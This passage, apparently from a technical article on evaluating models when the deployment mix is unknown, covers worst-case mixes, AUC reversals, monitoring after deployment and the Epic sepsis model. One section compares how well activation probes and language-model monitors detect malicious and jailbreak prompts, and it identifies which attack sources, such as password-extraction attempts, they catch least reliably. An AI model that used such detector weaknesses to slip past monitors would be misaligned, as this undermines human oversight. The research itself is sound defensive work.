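The problem is worse for the AUC. If the missing subgroup supplies 20% of the positives and 20% of the negatives, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of deployment pairs consist entirely of people from subgroups in the test set. The other 36% include at least one person from the missing subgroup. If the AUC for the known pairs is 0.90, the overall AUC could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.94.

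An outcome model will still produce predictions for the missing subgroup by extrapolating from other cases. The doubly robust estimator also uses these predictions, and it has no labelled cases from the subgroup to correct them. It therefore can't protect against the outcome model's errors in this subgroup, where they are most likely.

Evaluators should list the deployment subgroups that have few or no test cases before they calculate any weights. They can then collect labelled cases from those subgroups or limit the estimate to the population that the test set covers. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues limited their estimates to people who met the trial's entry criteria, which required at least 30 pack-years of smoking (equivalent to a pack a day for 30 years). Their estimates don't apply to lighter smokers, so a clinic that wants to screen them would first need outcome data from that group.

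## Worst cases and model comparisons when the deployment mix is unknown

A company about to release a product often can't say who will use it or what for, but it may know enough to rule out some mixes of users and uses. Evaluators can then report the model's lowest and highest scores under the remaining mixes.

### A range over plausible mixes

The worst plausible mix for accuracy is easy to find. Every subgroup first gets its smallest plausible share. The rest of the population then goes to the subgroup with the lowest accuracy until it reaches its largest plausible share, then to the subgroup with the next lowest, and so on. Starting with the highest accuracy instead gives the best plausible mix.

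Suppose a software team expects 20% to 50% of its tasks to need under 15 minutes of an engineer's time, 10% to 40% to need one to four hours, and none to need longer. If the models' success rates match those on SWE-bench Verified in the first section, GPT 5.5 would solve 71% to 83% of the team's tasks, and Claude Opus 5 would solve 94% to 97%.

Each end of a range also has sampling error. The benchmark has few tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, so the 95% interval for GPT 5.5's lower figure is about 64% to 77%. A range that allows for both the unknown mix and the small test set would be about 64% to 86%.

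If there are no limits on the mix, overall accuracy is lowest when every case comes from the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the subgroup accuracies. The worst subgroup's accuracy is therefore a lower limit for any mix of the tested subgroups, as long as accuracy within each subgroup stays the same.

Researchers who train models to cope with changing group proportions often report this score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *ProME* that rare groups contribute little to average performance, but errors on a rare group matter more if that group becomes common. For example, a model that identifies birds partly by the background may have high average accuracy and still fail on birds in unusual surroundings.

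The worst-group score is less useful for choosing between models. Suppose model X is 90% accurate in one group and 80% in another, while model Y is 99% and 79% accurate. X has the higher worst-group score, but its overall accuracy is higher only if the second group makes up more than 90% of the population. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) adds that the best achievable score differs between groups of patients, so the worst group may just be the hardest to predict.

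### The worst mix for the AUC

In the last section's hospital example, the overall AUC was 0.82 when group A made up 10% of patients. If the hospital knows only that this share is between 5% and 20%, the AUC is between 0.80 and 0.85. Sampling error widens this range to about 0.75–0.89.

In that example, the AUC rises steadily with group A's share, so its lowest and highest values are at the two ends of the range. This is not true in general. The earlier model ranks perfectly within each of two groups but scores one group entirely above the other. If the base rates are equal and one group's share is w, its overall AUC is 1 − w(1 − w). This is 1 when only one group is present and falls to a minimum of 0.75 at an equal mix. A table of within-group AUCs would not show this drop, because both are 1.

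The lowest between-group AUC is a lower limit on the overall AUC, but it is often too low to be useful. Here it is 0. The overall AUC could be that low only if all positives came from one group and all negatives from the other. Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that this can't happen under mixture shift, because a group that becomes more common adds both positives and negatives.

Evaluators therefore have to compute the overall AUC for many mixes. With two groups, they can try every whole percentage. Four groups in steps of 2.5 percentage points give 12,341 mixes, which is still easy for a computer. Fifteen groups in steps of 5 percentage points give about 1.4 billion mixes.

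### The average over the worst fraction of the population

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) introduces a measure that, unlike these calculations, doesn't need a list of subgroups. The evaluator chooses a minimum size, such as 20% of the population, and the properties that may define a subgroup, such as age, race and income. The measure is the model's highest average loss (its error, by the evaluator's chosen formula) in any subpopulation of at least that size that these properties can define.

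Let Z stand for the properties, μ(Z) for the model's expected loss on cases with those properties, and α for the minimum size. Then

worst-case loss = average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of cases where μ(Z) is highest

Financial analysts use the same calculation, which they call "conditional value at risk", to describe the average loss in an investment's worst outcomes.

On the test set with 90% easy cases and 10% hard ones, a model has an error rate of 5% on the easy cases and 30% on the hard ones. The worst 10% of the population consists of all the hard cases, so accuracy there is 70%. The worst 20% is half hard and half easy, so accuracy there is 82.5%. Accuracy for the whole population is 92.5%.

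Evaluators can also set a minimum acceptable performance and find the smallest fraction of cases for which worst-case performance still meets it. In the example, if accuracy must be at least 85%, this fraction is 25%. The model is then at least 85% accurate on every subpopulation defined by difficulty that contains at least a quarter of the cases.

Nobody observes μ(Z) directly, since each case has only one loss. If evaluators simply took the cases with the highest observed losses, they would select the model's mistakes and find an accuracy of zero. Li and colleagues instead use two parts of the data:

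1. On one part, train a second model to predict the evaluated model's loss from Z.
2. On the other part, select the fraction α of cases with the highest predicted losses.
3. Average the predicted losses of the selected cases, then add the average difference between their actual and predicted losses.

The correction in step 3 makes the result roughly equal to the actual average loss of the selected cases. The estimate can still be too optimistic if the second model predicts losses poorly, because it will then select nearly random cases, and the average loss of this "worst" fraction will be close to the overall average.

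The researchers applied the measure to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They suggest choosing α based on the size of a group that matters, such as the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 and over, which made up about 5% of the data. In the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well on that 5% as three other methods, two of them much more complex, so the worst case gave no reason to prefer a complex method.

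They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from before 2014, three were 61% accurate, and the fourth was 59% accurate but had the best average loss. A model based on CLIP did best on the worst-case measure, computed on the same images. The table shows the results on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy, early images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
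|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based model | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% |
| DenseNet, trained for stability across regions or periods | 59% | 51% | 31% |

The model that ranked best on the measure also did best later, although the measure used no later images. But this is one success in a comparison of four models, and the researchers included the CLIP-based model because earlier work had found such models to be robust.

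The measure also works only for scores that average over single cases, so it doesn't apply to the AUC.

### Worst cases that describe no real population

A worst case may describe a population that could never exist. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives the example of a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the test result. The order is informative because doctors test people they suspect are ill. The researchers used a related measure to find the worst 20% of cases when testing practice changes. This group consisted of healthy patients who were always tested and sick patients who never were, a pattern that would not occur in any hospital.

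They propose describing the possible changes directly. An evaluator might let the log-odds of testing rise or fall by at most 1, separately for sick and healthy patients. If doctors now test half of the sick patients, that rate could move to anywhere from 27% to 73%. The evaluator then searches for the combination of changes within these limits that gives the worst performance. The evaluator needs to know how the data arise, and the limit of 1 is itself a judgement, but at least other people can understand and debate it.

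Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too conservative in some applications. It is still useful as a first check. If performance is acceptable even in the worst 5%, the evaluator doesn't need to decide which populations are realistic. If it isn't, they have to find out whether the selected cases resemble any group that could become common.

The same applies to limits on subgroup shares. A hospital could take the highest and lowest monthly share of each subgroup over several years and widen that range by a margin. Movahhedrad and colleagues say that evaluators need outside reasons for their limits, because choosing a convenient range after seeing the results changes the claim.

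### A model that wins in every group and loses overall

Uncertainty about the mix matters less when one model is better under every plausible mix. For accuracy, a model that scores higher in every subgroup also scores higher under any mix of them, so a team can prefer Claude Opus 5 to GPT 5.5 without knowing how long its tasks will be.

For the AUC, it is not enough. Model A is the model above with perfect rankings within each group. In both groups, model B gives every negative a score of 0, 85% of positives a score of 1, and the other 15% a score of −1, so its AUC is 0.85 under any mix. The results below assume that both groups have the same base rate.

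| Share of the smaller group | AUC of model A | AUC of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 18% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Model A scores 15 points higher within each group but 10 points lower when the groups are mixed equally. It falls behind once the smaller group exceeds about 18% of the population.

With two groups, evaluators can test for such a reversal without trying every mix. Let π₁ and π₂ be the base rates, and let d(g,h) be A's AUC minus B's for positives from group g and negatives from group h. Compute

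D₁ = π₁(1 − π₁) d(1,1)

D₂ = π₂(1 − π₂) d(2,2)

M = ½ [π₁(1 − π₂) d(1,2) + π₂(1 − π₁) d(2,1)]

Model A is at least as good as B under every mix if and only if D₁ and D₂ are not negative and M + √(D₁D₂) ≥ 0. In the example with base rates of 50%, D₁ and D₂ are both 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. The between-group differences are +0.15 and −0.85, so M is −0.0875. M + √(D₁D₂) is therefore −0.05, so the ranking reverses and B is better under some mixes.

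### Reversals that need three or more groups

Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that, with many groups, checking every pair isn't enough to show that one model beats another under every mix. For any number of groups K and any smaller number m, there are two models, A and B, such that A beats B under every mix of up to m groups but loses when all K groups are equally common.

Their proof extends the example above. With three groups, model A's AUC is at least 0.75 under any mix of two of them, but 0.67 when all three are equally common. A model B whose AUC is always 0.71 scores lower than A under every mix of two groups, but higher when all three are equally common. In the same construction with ten groups, checking every mix of nine groups can still miss a reversal, but B's lead is then less than 0.003. Missed reversals of this kind are large only if evaluators stop at mixes of a few groups.

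They also prove that deciding whether one model wins under every mix is coNP-hard, which means that there is probably no method that is both exact and fast for every large set of groups. Their audit therefore has three possible outcomes:

- **Certified:** A is at least as good as B under every mix in the chosen range.
- **Reversal:** B is better under a specific mix, which the audit reports along with its distance from a reference mix.
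- **Unresolved:** the data or the computing time do not settle the question.

With up to four groups, the audit finds the answer exactly. With more, it tries a grid of mixes in which every share is a multiple of 1/m. A mix between grid points could be worse than any on the grid, so the audit makes an allowance for it:

worst gap over all mixes ≥ (m × worst gap on the grid − largest within-group gap) / (m − 1)

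The gap here is A's AUC minus B's. Suppose m is 40 and the largest gap within a group is 0.15. If the gap is at least 0.01 everywhere on the grid, it is at least (40 × 0.01 − 0.15) / 39 = 0.006 under every mix, so the audit certifies A's lead. If the smallest gap on the grid is 0.003, the formula gives −0.001 and the comparison is unresolved.

The distance to a reversal is the smallest share of the population that has to move between groups before model B leads model A by a meaningful amount, such as 0.01. In the two-group example, this distance is 20% when the population starts entirely in one group. A user who expects much smaller changes can keep model A.

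### How often comparisons reverse in real data

Movahhedrad and colleagues applied the audit to the 35 uncertainty methods described earlier. Each method is meant to score a language model's wrong answers higher than its right ones. All the answers came from one model, Stable LM 2 12B, so the study compares methods of detecting errors, not language models. The 11,019 questions came from MMLU (exam questions), CoQA (questions about stories), GSM8K (school mathematics) and TriviaQA (trivia).

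The researchers divided the questions into two halves, using one to decide which method was ahead in each of the 595 pairs and the other to check the results. In 239 pairs, the leading method won on all four question sets in the second half, but in 66 of those pairs (28%) it lost under some mix of the four sets.

All 66 reversals disappeared after the conversion to ranks within each question set that an earlier section described. The researchers had fitted it on the first half of the data. The paper also gives a mathematical reason. If each method has the same distribution of scores in every group, then

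A's AUC − B's AUC = Σ_g w_g π_g (1 − π_g) d(g,g) / [p(1 − p)]

where w_g is a group's share and p is the overall base rate, as before. The between-group terms have dropped out, and a model that wins in every group must win under every mix. In the two-group example, this conversion would raise model A's AUC to 1 at every mix. An evaluator who finds a reversal should therefore consider rescaling the model's scores before rejecting it, although rescaling can also remove real differences in risk between groups.

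After rescaling, the winner still depended on the mix in 347 of the 595 pairs, mostly because each method was better on some question sets. The researchers also tested seven methods on a smaller language model, Qwen3-1.7B. In only four of the 21 pairs did the same method win in all four sets, and in one of those pairs, that method had the lower overall score. It trailed by 0.037 before rescaling and 0.026 afterwards, though the second difference could be due to chance.

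The results also depend heavily on how answers are marked. The original marking counted a CoQA answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer character for character. A more lenient rule changed the mark for 676 of the 2,000 CoQA answers. The table shows two comparisons, each under the mix that had produced a reversal in the first half of the data. Positive numbers mean the first method has the higher AUC.

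| | Token entropy against Mahalanobis distance | Sequence probability against disagreement between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest lead in any question set | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Equal mix of all four sets | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| Selected mix, original marking | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Selected mix, marking rules suited to each set | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| Selected mix, marking by the software AlignScore | +0.31 | −0.05 |

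The first reversal disappears with either of the other two kinds of marking, but the second remains. In the first half of the data, the researchers found 62 reversals among methods that won in every set. Under the same mixes in the second half, 55 of these were still reversals with the original marking, but only 13 were with all three kinds. The count of 66 therefore describes these scores and labels, and is a poor estimate of how often reversals occur in general.

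Every reversal in these data also appeared under some mix of just two question sets. The theorem about larger numbers of groups describes a possible case, but the researchers found no example of it here.

Results were more stable for images. The researchers took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that adds 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and noise. They compared four confidence scores for detecting an image classifier's mistakes, two at a time and at three levels of damage, which gave 18 comparisons. With the damage grouped into four families, 15 comparisons had a winner in every family, and the audit certified all 15. With all 15 kinds as separate groups, 14 had a winner in every group. The audit certified ten of these, left three unresolved and found one reversal, of at least 0.05. The results may be more stable because all four scores come from the same outputs of the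 same classifier, so damage may shift them in similar ways.

These certificates apply only to the tested cases. To extend them to a whole population, the audit must allow for sampling error, which takes a lot of data. In a simulation of the three-group example, where B's true lead at an equal mix is 0.04, the audit never confirmed the reversal with 2,000 cases per group. It confirmed the reversal in 32 of 500 attempts with 8,000 cases per group, and in all 500 with 32,000.

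### Detectors tested on different sources of attacks

People who run detectors for harmful requests rarely know the mix of requests in advance, because attackers choose what to send. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to flag malicious prompts, including attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. They left each dataset out of the training data in turn and tested the probe on it. They computed a separate AUC for each of the nine datasets that contain malicious prompts, using the same harmless prompts as negatives each time.

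Because the negatives are the same for every attack source, the overall AUC for any mix of attacks is the average of the nine sources' AUCs, weighted by each source's share of the attacks. As with accuracy, the worst mix therefore contains only the source with the lowest AUC. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was about 0.80 on the deepset dataset, 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.83 on Mosscap, which contains attempts to extract a password. It was close to 1 on some other sources.

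David and Fomin also tried adding a short instruction after the user's prompt to make the probe more accurate. An instruction to read the message carefully changed the average AUC by only −0.004, but it lowered the AUC on Mosscap from 0.83 to 0.63 and raised it on deepset and HarmBench. If the other eight sources are equally common, this instruction helps when attacks like those in Mosscap make up less than about a tenth of the total, and hurts when they make up more. Asking the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign worked better, raising the average AUC by 0.038 and the AUC on deepset and HarmBench by about 0.10 each.

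Other comparisons of detectors depend on the source too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared probes with language models used as monitors. The probes did about as well as the monitors on most datasets. They beat all but one of the monitors on a collection of adversarial prompts, but did worse than nearly all of them on conversations about mental health. The researchers don't know why the probes did badly on those conversations.

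A worst case over known sources doesn't cover new kinds of attack. Training on all but one source and testing on the one left out gives some idea of how a detector would do on them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising a dataset's style.

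Part of that drop may come from pooling scores across probes. The AUC of 0.912 combines scores from a different probe for each left-out dataset. If the probes use slightly different scales, the pooled AUC will be too low, as it is for model A. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 percentage points on the six that Fomin could compare directly.

### Searching for cases where better models do worse

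Developers often choose between models before they have any data from the place of use. They pick the one with the highest accuracy on familiar data, because many studies have found that such models also tend to be the most accurate on unfamiliar data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a paper presented at the conference NeurIPS, asked whether this pattern holds for all parts of the unfamiliar data. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a large subset of cases where it reverses:

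1. Train many different models on the familiar data and measure each one's accuracy there.
2. Record which unfamiliar cases each model gets right.
3. Give every unfamiliar case a weight s between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights to minimise

correlation(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the selected cases) + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

Here S is the number of cases to select, and λ controls how strictly the method keeps to that number. The correlation across models is positive if models with higher familiar accuracy also do better on the selected cases, and negative if they do worse.

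The strongest result came from 1,800 models that judge whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The familiar images came from four collections, and the 71,433 unfamiliar ones came from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across all the unfamiliar images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 of them (77%).

Most of the images can go against the overall pattern if the difference on the remaining images is large enough. Suppose a model with higher familiar accuracy scores one point lower than another model on the selected 77% of images and ten points higher on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then higher by 0.77 × (−1) + 0.23 × 10, or about 1.5 points. A hospital whose patients mostly resemble the selected images would still be better off with the other model.

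An optimiser that is free to choose among thousands of images might find a negative correlation by exploiting chance. The researchers ran several checks against this and other explanations:

- They measured the correlation on models that the method had not used to select the images. It remained negative even when these models had entirely different architectures, although it was weaker.
- Random subsets had about the same strong positive correlation as the full data.
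- Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not simply the hardest ones.
- A rank correlation, which outlying models affect less, gave similar results.

These checks make it unlikely that the result is due to which models the researchers used to select the images. They don't test it on new images, and the method chose the existing ones based on the models' results on them. As with any discovered subgroup, a stronger test would apply a fixed description of the subset to new X-rays.

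Some properties were more common in the subset than in the full data, including a group of conditions affecting the lining around the lungs (68% against 61%), but a seven-point difference can't explain a change from 0.86 to −0.60.

Wrong labels could also contribute. A good model disagrees with a wrong label more often than a poor model does, so accuracy on mislabelled images falls as models improve. The check with the most misclassified images makes it less likely that wrong labels explain the whole effect, but doesn't rule out that they explain part of it.

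The size of the subset varied widely between datasets. For PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 images, or 6%. A correlation also doesn't measure how much the models differ in accuracy, and it can be −0.60 whether they differ by half a point or by ten.

OODSelect can therefore show that a positive overall correlation hides many cases with the opposite pattern. It can't estimate how a model will perform at deployment, because nobody has shown that the selected images correspond to the patients of any real hospital. A developer choosing between models with similar overall scores could use it to find images on which the models disagree, then ask a radiologist whether the next hospital is likely to see many similar images.

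## Checking the estimate after deployment

Once a model is in use, evaluators can label some of the new cases and compare the model's score on them with their estimate. If performance has fallen, they need to know how much of the fall comes from a change in the mix of subgroups and how much from changes inside the subgroups, for example in the patients, the labels or the way a hospital records its data.

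### Splitting a decline into two parts

Evaluators can separate the two causes by changing one thing at a time. They first apply the deployment mix to the subgroup accuracies from the test, then replace those accuracies with the new ones:

change in overall accuracy = Σ_k (w′_k − w_k) a_k + Σ_k w′_k (a′_k − a_k)

Here w_k and a_k are the test shares and accuracies, as before, and w′_k and a′_k are those at deployment. The first sum is the part due to the mix, and the second is due to changes inside subgroups.

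The model that earlier got 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones right gets 93% and 60% right at deployment, where half of the cases are hard.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Mix | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 95% | 70% | 90/10 | 92.5% |
| Test accuracies, deployment mix | 95% | 70% | 50/50 | 82.5% |
| Deployment | 93% | 60% | 50/50 | 76.5% |

Accuracy falls by 16 points, of which 10 come from the change in the mix of cases and 6 from lower accuracy within the subgroups. The hard cases account for 5 of those 6 points (0.5 × 10) and the easy cases for 1 (0.5 × 2).

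The result depends on the order of the steps. If the accuracies change first, overall accuracy goes from 92.5% to 89.7% and then to 76.5%, so the changes within subgroups account for only 2.8 points of the drop and the change in mix for 13.2. The two orders divide the drop differently by 3.2 points because the accuracy gap between easy and hard cases widened by 8 points while 0.4 of the population moved from easy to hard (0.4 × 8 = 3.2). Both orders are valid, but changing the mix first is more useful for checking an estimate, because reweighting would have predicted the intermediate figure of 82.5%. The remaining six points are the error in that prediction.

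Part of that error may be due to chance. With 100 hard cases in the test and 200 at deployment, the ten-point drop on hard cases has a standard error of almost six points.

The AUC needs an extra step, because the weights of the pairs depend on the subgroups' base rates as well as their shares. Evaluators can change the shares first, then the base rates, then the within-group and between-group AUCs. In the earlier hospital example, the new mix lowered the expected AUC from 0.90 to 0.82. If the AUC within group B turns out to be 0.70 instead of 0.77, and everything else is as expected, the hospital will measure an overall AUC of about 0.78. The new mix would then account for about two thirds of the total fall.

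### Finding where and why performance fell

This split requires a list of subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SHIFT that searches for the subgroups itself. SHIFT splits a decline in performance the same way, but uses combinations of features in place of subgroups. One part comes from a change in how common each combination is (covariate shift). The other, called "outcome shift" in the paper, comes from a change in outcomes among cases with the same features.

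The user first chooses the smallest subgroup that matters, such as 5% of the population, and the largest acceptable decline. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. On one half of the data, train models to predict how often the evaluated model makes mistakes on a given kind of case, before and after the change.
2. Use these predictions to pick out a subgroup where covariate shift seems to have caused an unacceptable decline, and another where outcome shift seems to have done so.
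3. On the other half of the data, test whether each decline really exceeds the limit.
4. If it does, test whether a change in only one variable, or a few, could explain it.

In simulations with 8,000 cases from each population, SHIFT detected an outcome shift confined to one subgroup in 56% of attempts and a covariate shift in 94%. The better of two general tests for changes in data detected them in 26% and 46%. SHIFT did not flag a variable that had changed but had no effect on the outcome, while three other methods did. It missed the outcome shift almost half of the time, so a negative result is weak evidence that every subgroup is fine.

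The fourth step has the opposite weakness, because SHIFT flags a variable as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out. With little data, it can rule out very few variables, so it may flag some that had nothing to do with the decline.

In one real example, Singh and colleagues used SHIFT to search for subgroups in which a model had become less accurate. The model predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a hospital that serves many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 42% of the new patients. If that subgroup's share had been the same at both hospitals, its decline would account for the entire average decline. SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers checked the records and found that the two hospitals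 had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift no longer detected a significant decline.

### When a stable score hides a problem

Evaluators might look for causes only after the overall score falls. But changes in different subgroups can cancel out, and so can a change in the mix and a change inside a subgroup. The model with easy and hard cases could keep its accuracy of 92.5% in both of these situations:

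| | Share of hard cases | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10% | 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Easy cases improve, hard cases get worse | 10% | 97% | 52% | 92.5% |
| Hard cases get worse but become rarer | 5% | 95% | 45% | 92.5% |

An overall score can rise even when the model performs poorly in a subgroup. In their second example, Singh and colleagues trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then applied it to Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, but the retrained model's AUC in one subgroup was only 0.42.

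The researchers also tried a narrower update that changed the model only for the subgroup and the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged. Its AUC was 0.75 overall and 0.66 in the subgroup that the general update had harmed. The 95% intervals for that subgroup are wide (0.25 to 0.59 after the general update and 0.47 to 0.84 after the narrower one), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Routine monitoring should therefore record each important subgroup's share and score separately. Few medical products seem to come with a plan for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

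The choice of which cases to label greatly affects how precise the estimates are. Suppose a company can label 500 cases a month, and 10% of its cases are hard. A random sample will contain about 50 hard cases, which gives a standard error of 6.5 points for accuracy on them. If the company labels 250 easy and 250 hard cases instead, that standard error falls to 2.9 points. The company can still estimate overall accuracy by weighting the accuracy on each group by the group's share of all cases, and the standard error of that estimate rises only from 1.2 to 1.3 points.

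A hospital that tests ten subgroups every month at the 5% level should expect about six false alarms a year if nothing changes. Dolin and colleagues recommend statistical procedures designed for long series of tests, which limit the share of false alarms however often the hospital tests. They also suggest testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin that matters to patients, so that trivial declines don't raise an alarm.

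In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) describe a free program that compares data from different months or hospitals and shows which ones stand out. It also measures performance across these batches, but it trains new models on each batch to do so. The results show how well a typical model carries over from one period or hospital to another, so users still have to evaluate their own model separately.

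### Late and missing labels

All of these checks need correct labels for new cases. Dolin and colleagues note that these labels are often late, expensive or unavailable, and list monitoring with few labels as an open problem.

Late labels can distort measured performance because some outcomes become known sooner than others. Take a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A return is known on the day it happens, but a patient can't be recorded as not returning until the 30 days are over. An evaluator who includes every outcome known so far will therefore overestimate the share of patients who return. It is safer to wait until everyone discharged in a given month has had the full 30 days before evaluating that month, and to monitor the patient mix and the model's scores in the meantime.

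Missing labels are a bigger problem when the model influences who gets a label. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the model flags 80 of them. Doctors test everyone the model flags but only half of the others, so they find 80 + 10 = 90 cases. The recorded sensitivity is then 80/90, or 89%, but the true sensitivity is 80%. If doctors trust the model more and test fewer unflagged patients, the recorded sensitivity will rise further. A hospital can correct this by testing a random sample of unflagged patients and giving them more weight.

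Treatment can make a model look less accurate than it is. If an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient in time, the predicted event may never happen, and the records will show a false alarm. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that correct timestamps don't solve this problem, because it comes from the effect of treatment on the outcome.

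### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known check of a deployed medical model involved several of these difficulties. The model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies health record software to many US hospitals, scores patients' risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

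In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the hospital's alert threshold.

Epic's evaluation and Michigan's measured different things, so the gap of 0.13 to 0.20 may not all be a decline between Epic's test hospitals and Michigan. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and removed scores from patients whom the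 model flagged only after a clinician had intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considers its definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

The patients, the definition of sepsis and the predictions that counted all changed at once, so we can't tell from the 2021 comparison how much each contributed to the gap. We also can't separate the effect of the subgroup mix from the effect of changes within subgroups without subgroup results from both evaluations, based on the same definition of sepsis.

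*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later isolated one of these factors by changing only which predictions counted, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. Each patient's score was the highest one before the cut-off.

| Predictions that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
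| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the same model at the same hospital can look very good or no better than chance. Epic's range lies between the first two rows, so a difference in timing could explain the whole gap, although this doesn't prove that it did.

Kamran and colleagues conclude that the model mostly recognised sepsis after doctors had. They also tested a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, so some of the first model's drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is probably due to having less information early in a stay. Yang and colleagues add that an earlier cut-off changes which predictions and outcomes are included, so the difference between AUCs at two cut-offs can't show how much the model's performance depends on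 clinicians' judgement.

The model's performance also depends on the patients. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared its performance at nine hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. According to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%, and 0.72 at the two with rates below 5%. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. This is a more likely explanation than the sepsis rate itself, because a higher base rate alone doesn't lower the AUC. Patel and colleagues calculated an average AUC of 0.65 across 11 results from three studies, and all 11 were below Epic's range.

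Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Its developers trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's AUC was 0.80 to 0.90 when the test counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

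The new version did better where more cases of sepsis began in the emergency department.

| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Sepsis rate | AUC of version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 5.9% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 7.1% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 3.7% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 2.2% | 0.92 |

The mix of early and late cases seems to explain part of this, since sepsis that begins later in a stay is harder to predict, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. If the negatives were alike everywhere and only the share of early cases differed, the Michigan and Emory figures would imply an AUC of about 0.97 for early cases and 0.72 for later ones. MetroHealth's AUC should then have been about 0.87, but it was 0.92. The four systems had also tuned the model separately,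 so they were not using exactly the same one. Wong and colleagues didn't report results separately for early and late cases, which would have shown directly how much the mix mattered.

Two other features of the study could make the new version look better than it is. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC doesn't measure the model's performance on them. The definition of sepsis also requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

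### A system that changes its own mix

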